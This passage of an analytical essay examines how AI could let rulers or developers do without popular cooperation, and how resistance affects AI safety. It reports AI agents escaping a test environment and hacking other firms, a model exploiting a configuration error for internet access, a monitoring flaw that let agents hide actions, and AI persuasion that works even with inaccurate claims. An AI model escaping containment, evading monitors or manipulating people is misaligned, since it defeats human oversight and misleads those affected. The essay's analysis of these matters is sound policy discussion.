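A government that can identify its opponents still needs someone to arrest them or shoot at them. Surveillance did not save East Germany's government when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989. The security forces did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991 hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Both cases fit Arendt's account, since the people who held the weapons would not use them.

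There is much less evidence for automated force than for surveillance, because no government has yet put down an uprising with weapons that need no soldiers. Drones have caused a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, but drone units still rely on pilots, mechanics, drivers and factory workers. Holding a city means searching buildings, running prisons and keeping the water on for years, and machines are less able to do these things than to destroy a vehicle. But a ruler might not need to hold a city if the threat of a precise strike on anyone who organised opposition kept people at home.

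Keeping a human involved in military operations, as Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to do, would protect against a machine that starts a war by itself, but it would not protect citizens from their own ruler. Arendt's man with the button would satisfy this rule because he is human. To protect citizens, a rule would have to require the consent of several people who could safely refuse. Soldiers provide that check now, though no one designed it.

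### Persuasion

Surveillance and force would let a ruler manage without people believing in his right to rule, while persuasion could create that belief. If AI can persuade people to accept a ruler, legitimacy would still support stability, but it would no longer restrain whoever controlled the AI.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for them and could win up to £1,000. It shifted opinions 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking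 to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had misled them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that earlier studies conflict on whether tailoring messages to the individual makes them much more persuasive.

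A single conversation with an AI would give a ruler very little lasting support. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, AI persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

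A ruler who controlled a popular chatbot could keep using it to persuade people, because they could decide which positions it argues for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this kind of control could give power to the companies that build persuasive AI, even if all campaigners had equal access to it. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. The effect on legitimacy probably depends on whether people hear from one persuader or several, so a state that permitted only one chatbot would have far more to gain than a company with competitors.

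The experiments dealt with ordinary policies, and the participants had agreed to take part. Someone who has just lost a job to automation may be much harder to convince that the company responsible had a right to decide. Argument can also do little about what people see for themselves. Britain's government had ample opportunity to explain the poll tax, but people still knew how much they had to pay.

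### What a ruler would still need

The ruler's opponents will have AI too. It can help a small group draft lawsuits, translate leaflets and raise money, or do serious damage. A ruler who has automated the police, the army and the economy needs all of them to keep working, so an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Arendt quoted a forecast that biological weapons would let "small groups of individuals" upset the strategic balance, and that danger would grow if AI made expert knowledge easier to use. But a ruler with a decisive lead would have better systems than its opponents and could restrict theirs. Nobody knows which side would gain more. AI may well help opponents more with sabotage than with building an alternative government, and Przeworski thought the alternative mattered most.

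An automated state would also depend on data centres, power lines and communication cables, which are vulnerable to attack. A small group caused a blackout in Berlin early in 2026. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Until robots can run those factories and repair the grid, thousands of engineers and technicians will still be able to refuse to do that work, and many of them will live in countries the ruler does not govern. Rival states can attack the hardware as well, so AI might stop a ruler depending on its own citizens well before it protected the ruler from foreign governments.

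Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, gave a different reason for doubt in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations have to redesign their work before they can use a new technology well. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to get most of the benefit from electric motors. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI systems.

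This view is mainly about how fast people adopt AI systems, so rapid progress in what the systems can do does not refute it. But a security service may adopt them faster than a hospital or a bank, because it faces fewer lawsuits and can accept more mistakes. In China, police were buying more facial recognition within three months of an episode of unrest. Buying a tool is quicker than using it well, but the security institutions that matter most to a worried ruler are probably among the quickest to change.

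### The closing window

If AI replaces most human cooperation, it will probably do so gradually. AI software may replace clerks, analysts and censors before machines replace soldiers, nurses and electricians. The engineers who maintain the AI systems may be the people rulers need for longest. Perceived legitimacy protects stability most at the start, when officials can still stall, workers can strike and taxpayers can cheat. Near the end, it does very little to protect stability, except among the few people rulers still need.

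In Weber's terms, automation would increase the number of helpless subjects and shrink the ruler's staff, making the staff cheaper to reward. A ruler could make 5,000 engineers and guards very rich for much less than it would cost to govern 50 million people well.

This timetable applies mainly to a state or company that keeps developing AI. A coalition that enforced a halt before AI could replace most workers would keep needing inspectors, officials and honest researchers for as long as the halt lasted, although it could still use existing AI systems to improve its surveillance. Legitimacy would therefore keep its practical value longer under an enforced halt than in any other kind of imposed transition. A halt would also preserve whatever influence ordinary people have over their own governments, which may matter to people who do not care much about extinction.

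### Seeking consent or hurrying

A steering actor that expects to need people less and less could seek their consent now, while their refusal could still wreck its plans. Or it could hurry through the years when refusal is a threat and ignore people afterwards. Which is better for the actor depends on how long those years last.

Suppose that resistance costs the actor an amount R in a year when people still supply all the cooperation it needs, and that this cost falls steadily to zero over T years. The total cost of being illegitimate is then

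RT/2

Suppose also that winning consent would remove the resistance but delay the project by two years, and that each year of delay costs D. Consent is then worth seeking if 2D is less than RT/2. If people remain necessary for 20 years, as the normal-technology view would suggest, this holds as long as a year of delay costs less than five times as much as a year of resistance at its worst. If they remain necessary for only two years, a year of delay must cost less than half as much as a year of resistance at its worst.

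An actor that does not know which of these worlds it is in should lean towards planning for the slow one, because illegitimacy would do it more harm there. With an even chance of two years and of 20, the expected loss from resistance is 5.5R, over half of what it would be if the actor were certain of 20 years. Hurrying could also provoke more resistance. If the actor cuts T from ten years to five but alarms people enough to double R, the loss stays the same.

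This calculation leaves out the possibility that resistance stops the project altogether. That risk is highest early on, when staff can leak the plans and rival states can sabotage the data centres, and an actor that fails then will never reach the point where it no longer needs anyone's compliance. This strengthens the case for seeking consent from the people and governments able to stop the project, but it does little to strengthen the case for seeking everyone else's. A ruthless actor could win over its engineers, its army and its strongest rival, and proceed without the consent of the rest of the population.

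### What it means for the ruled

People who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it early. Someone who would tolerate an AI company if strikes would still work in ten years may want to strike now if they expect strikes to stop working by then. But automation would probably take that leverage away gradually, so people could lose it without any single event prompting them to act.

A promise that a ruler makes while it needs people is worth little if the ruler can break it later. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that nineteenth-century European elites gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution and could not credibly promise higher spending on the poor instead. Everyone knew that the elites might withdraw the spending once the danger passed, and the vote was harder to take back. Even the vote depended on people who would object if someone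 cancelled the next election, and on soldiers who might side with them. In a state with an automated army, a promise would need protection that did not rely on either group.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, that independent experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several organisations have access to the most capable systems so that no leader has sole use of them. These measures are easier to demand while companies still need workers, customers and planning permission. A steering actor that agreed to them early would give people a better reason to trust it than a statement about its intentions would.

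All of them depend on somebody who can notice a breach and is willing to act on it. In a largely automated state, that would mostly be the engineers and auditors who still had access to the systems, and the ruler would pay them better than anyone else.

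## Whether resistance makes AI development less safe or safer

The argument against imposing an AI transition assumes that resistance makes AI development less safe, meaning that it raises the chance that developers lose control of very powerful AI or that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. People who resist usually believe the opposite, or are not thinking about the safety of AI systems at all. A town that refuses a data centre, for example, may protect its water supply without changing that chance. Engineers and auditors who could notice a ruler misusing AI can already notice a company cutting corners, so resistance affects safety partly through its effect on them.

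### Secrecy, security and party politics

A developer that expects protests has a reason to hide bad news. In 1965 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had a new study estimating that the worst reactor accident could kill about 45,000 people. It chose not to publish the study, partly because it feared the public's reaction, and released the papers only in 1973. An AI company whose model tries to escape during a test could withhold the result for the same reason.

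So far, opposition to AI seems to have reduced secrecy more than it has increased it. Developers' non-disclosure agreements with local officials helped to cause the opposition, and the newsletter Gradient Flow suggests that companies may have signed them out of habit. Kump (2026) reports in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* that OpenAI's new terms rule out secret deals with local officials, and that in July it voided such an agreement with a county in Georgia. These promises apply to buildings rather than to what models do. But OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders cannot count the incidents that companies kept quiet, so this is weak evidence of reduced secrecy.

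Attacks could also divert effort from safety to physical protection, although there is no documented case of this at an AI company. Guards cost little compared with a data centre, and hiring them does not take researchers away from safety work. Tighter access controls might do more harm if they kept out external auditors or stopped employees from discussing their concerns with other teams. But some of these precautions also make it harder for a rival to steal a model.

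Violence could lead to harsher policing that closes off lawful ways to object. After the attack on Altman's home, Conor McGlynn wrote in Compact, drawing on Arendt's warning that violence tends to lead to more violence. Police have begun to monitor some peaceful opponents of data centres, but lawful opposition grew after the attacks of April 2026. In November, voters backed a ban or pause on data centres in 38 of 41 local ballot measures, according to an early count that Kump cites.

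Party politics could do more damage. Opposition to data centres crosses party lines, and about three in four voters in November opposed a new one in their community. The Los Angeles Times' *AI data centers are coming for federal land* (2026) quotes a conservative in Boulder City, Nevada, who left the Republican Party over the issue and joined "these crazy libs". But politicians may still divide by party. Sunnucks' *Data center diaspora* reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and several of their candidates had campaigned on moratoriums, while Trump has supported the industry throughout. If Republicans come to see every limit on AI as a Democratic project, a federal law on the most dangerous systems will be harder to pass. That has not happened everywhere, since the Republican governor of Texas paused approvals in August.

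### Where blocked projects go

Boulder City is the best-documented case of a project moving to another site after a refusal. In May 2026 the city's planning commission voted 6 to 1 against a data centre on city land. In June the federal Bureau of Land Management approved it on 88.5 acres of public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. The bureau had reused its approval of a solar farm because it considered the two projects essentially alike.

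Residents and an environmental group challenged the decision. KTNV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* reports that an Interior Department appeals board found the projects "fundamentally dissimilar", and that the bureau then withdrew its approval to review the decision. Although the developer had avoided the city's authority, it was still subject to environmental review law.

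After the council in Tucson, Arizona, rejected a data centre, the developer revised its plans and began building under the county's jurisdiction, according to the opinion column *Voters rejected data centers. Washington should listen*. Developers can also avoid local consent entirely. West Virginia exempts certified data centres from county and municipal rules, and WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026) describes plans to build on or near military bases, where local leaders may be unable to object.

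Not every blocked project reappears. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers* reports that Amazon dropped plans for four data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, and will use most of the land for housing and other development. Amazon might add the lost capacity at another site, but there is no report that it has.

Evidence that resistance is pushing projects abroad is thinner. Alphabet, which owns Google, announced a $15 billion data centre investment in Malaysia the day after the November elections, but it would have started planning the investment well before then. One consultant told Sunnucks that the elections had accelerated a move already under way. The head of a Hungarian technology recycling firm called the move "diversification, not an exodus".

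Moving a data centre a few kilometres across a city boundary takes away residents' say over noise, water and power lines, but it hardly changes the safety of the AI, because the same company trains the same model under much the same rules. Moving it abroad could affect safety more. Gradient Flow notes that governments may offer land and power in return for access to the most advanced models. A host government might also seize the equipment or refuse to admit inspectors, which would especially weaken an international halt to AI development.

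### How much delay a moratorium buys

Delay could make AI development safer by giving researchers and legislators time to catch up. In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on new data centres, covering those that need more than 50 megawatts. Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reports that it will last up to a year while officials write rules. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) describes a proposal that colleagues called "dead on arrival" in July but that the incoming governor had adopted by September.

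Sunnucks cites a Goldman Sachs analysis that moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned American data centres. Suppose that AI companies' total computing capacity would otherwise double every year, and that a share s of one year's planned additions does not arrive. At the end of that year the companies are behind schedule by

12 × [1 − log₂(2 − s)] months

If s is 45%, the delay is about 4.4 months. If half of the blocked projects find another site within the year, s falls to 22.5% and the delay to about two months. Delays to the largest training runs might be shorter still, because companies can prioritize those runs over ordinary customers.

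Whether a four-month delay would make AI development safer depends on who else slows down. An American delay of 4.4 months would use up most of the six-month lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimated, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead results in weaker precautions. A company short of chips may also cut safety tests before it cuts training. Delay is more likely to help if the law that imposes it also requires safety work, which the moratoriums so far do not.

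*New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that officials will study effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (La Nación) describes seven laws that California's governor signed in September, which concern disclosure about data centres, environmental studies and the grid. In 2025, California had already passed a law aimed at AI itself. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Legislators passed it before most of the data centre moratoriums, so those moratoriums cannot have produced it.

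Pressure can also bring in allies who weaken a policy. Micaela Lara Cadena, a New Mexico legislator who proposed the moratorium early, fears that colleagues who helped bring a huge data centre to the state are now backing a pause to weaken the rules that follow.

### Pauses that followed accidents

The clearest slowdowns of 2026 followed accidents. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. That month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had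 shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used the September pause to move training offline and have teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

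Protest had little to do with the timing of the pauses. Opponents had been blocking data centres for more than a year, and there is no record of a similar pause after the attack on Altman's home. Public hostility may still have made the pauses more likely, because a distrusted company has more to lose from a second accident. Outsiders cannot measure that effect without knowing what OpenAI would have done if the public had been indifferent.

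#### The White House accord

The effects of accidents and public pressure are harder to separate in the government's response. In June, Trump signed an order that lets federal agencies, if developers agree, vet advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy over fears for America's technological lead. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster relaying Politico, the investor David Sacks had called Trump to warn that the measure would slow innovation.

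On 29 September, after the summer's breaches and growing calls for regulation, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document promising four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", though Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

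CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord has no penalties, which in Levi's account of quasi-voluntary compliance reassure those who keep their promises that others will not cheat. The Federal Trade Commission might supply some, since it is already investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices and could treat a broken public promise as deception.

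### Employees inside AI companies

Staff can affect safety more directly than neighbours can, because they know what the models do. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI development might soon outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

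The letter was hardly a revolt, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that both companies welcomed the idea. Signatories disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* mentions a Google employee who thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

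John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another laboratory, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. An employee who reads 1,000 names learns that colleagues share the worry and know that others do too, which could make it easier to speak up later. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the July breach. Its organisers probably began work before the disclosure, since collecting so many signatures takes time, but the breach may well have persuaded some people to sign.

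Employees have also resisted pressure from the military. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 people urged the two companies to keep limits on military uses of AI. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. If only one company refuses such work, it loses the contract and changes little, so employees at its competitors matter as much as its own.

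Older cases suggest that this leverage can fade. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025. Staff do not always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many employees owned shares whose value depended on the company's growth. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

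### What opponents of nuclear power changed

Opponents of nuclear power made reactors safer by pressing for scrutiny of their emergency cooling systems. These systems cool a reactor that loses its normal water supply, and in the early 1970s small-scale tests in Idaho raised doubts about whether the standard design would work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, forced long public hearings on the issue, beginning in 1972. Under questioning, engineers from the government's own laboratories and staff admitted that they shared some of the doubts. The Atomic Energy Commission tightened its rules at the end of 1973, and Congress abolished it the following year, separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion.

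Outside pressure worked because it gave cautious insiders a forum. The hearings also dealt with the danger itself. Officials at a zoning meeting can refuse a data centre, but they don't decide whether the models trained there are safe. To have the same effect, opponents of AI would need something like a licensing hearing for a model.

The largest reforms followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. That year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors review each plant and compare it with the best ones. The industry was policing itself, as in the White House accord, but a federal regulator could shut a plant down, and an insurer owned by the utilities eventually required membership in the institute. Each company also knew that an accident at any one of them could ruin them all.

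Opposition also slowed nuclear power, though less than is often thought. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 through 1979. Lawsuits and stricter rules raised costs, but electricity demand was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made long projects expensive. Stopping reactors did not always make people safer. When Germany closed plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found that most of the resulting social cost came from deaths caused by air pollution.

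### Resistance to limits on AI

People also resist limits on AI, and this resistance reduces safety when the limits are well designed. The American government is among the most determined opponents. Common Dreams quotes Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, saying in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Republican legislators tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate rejected it. Companies and researchers also object. Willison (2026) describes an open letter, published shortly before *Pacing the Frontier*, that defends open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its supporters want to protect a tradition of shared software, and some would regard a ban on publishing models as an imposition.

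Officials may resist safety rules if they distrust the motives behind them. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission's chairman has warned that companies could use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors. If regulators suspect this motive at home, a rival government will suspect it when the countries with the best AI propose an international halt.

Continuing in secret would be the worst response to an enforced halt. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the government in Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Secrecy hampered outside investigation and left other governments unaware of the danger. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty voluntarily, so a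 government can hide a programme even when the rule against it was not imposed.

Suppose a share v of AI development would continue in secret under a halt, and each unit of it would be k times as dangerous as open development because it would be unaudited and rushed. If risk is proportional to the amount of development, total risk under the halt is vk times the risk without one. If 5% of the work continues at ten times the danger, the halt cuts the risk by half. If researchers and governments think the halt is illegitimate and 15% continues at the same tenfold danger, the risk is 50% higher than with no halt.

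Risk is probably not proportional to the scale of evasion. A hidden project with few chips might never build anything dangerous, which would make the halt look better, but a single hidden project that succeeded could be enough for a catastrophe. Staff in a secret laboratory who see their model behave dangerously cannot ask outsiders for help without revealing that the laboratory exists. An enforcer could remove part of that obstacle by offering amnesty to those who report such behavior, though this would also make breaking the rules less risky.
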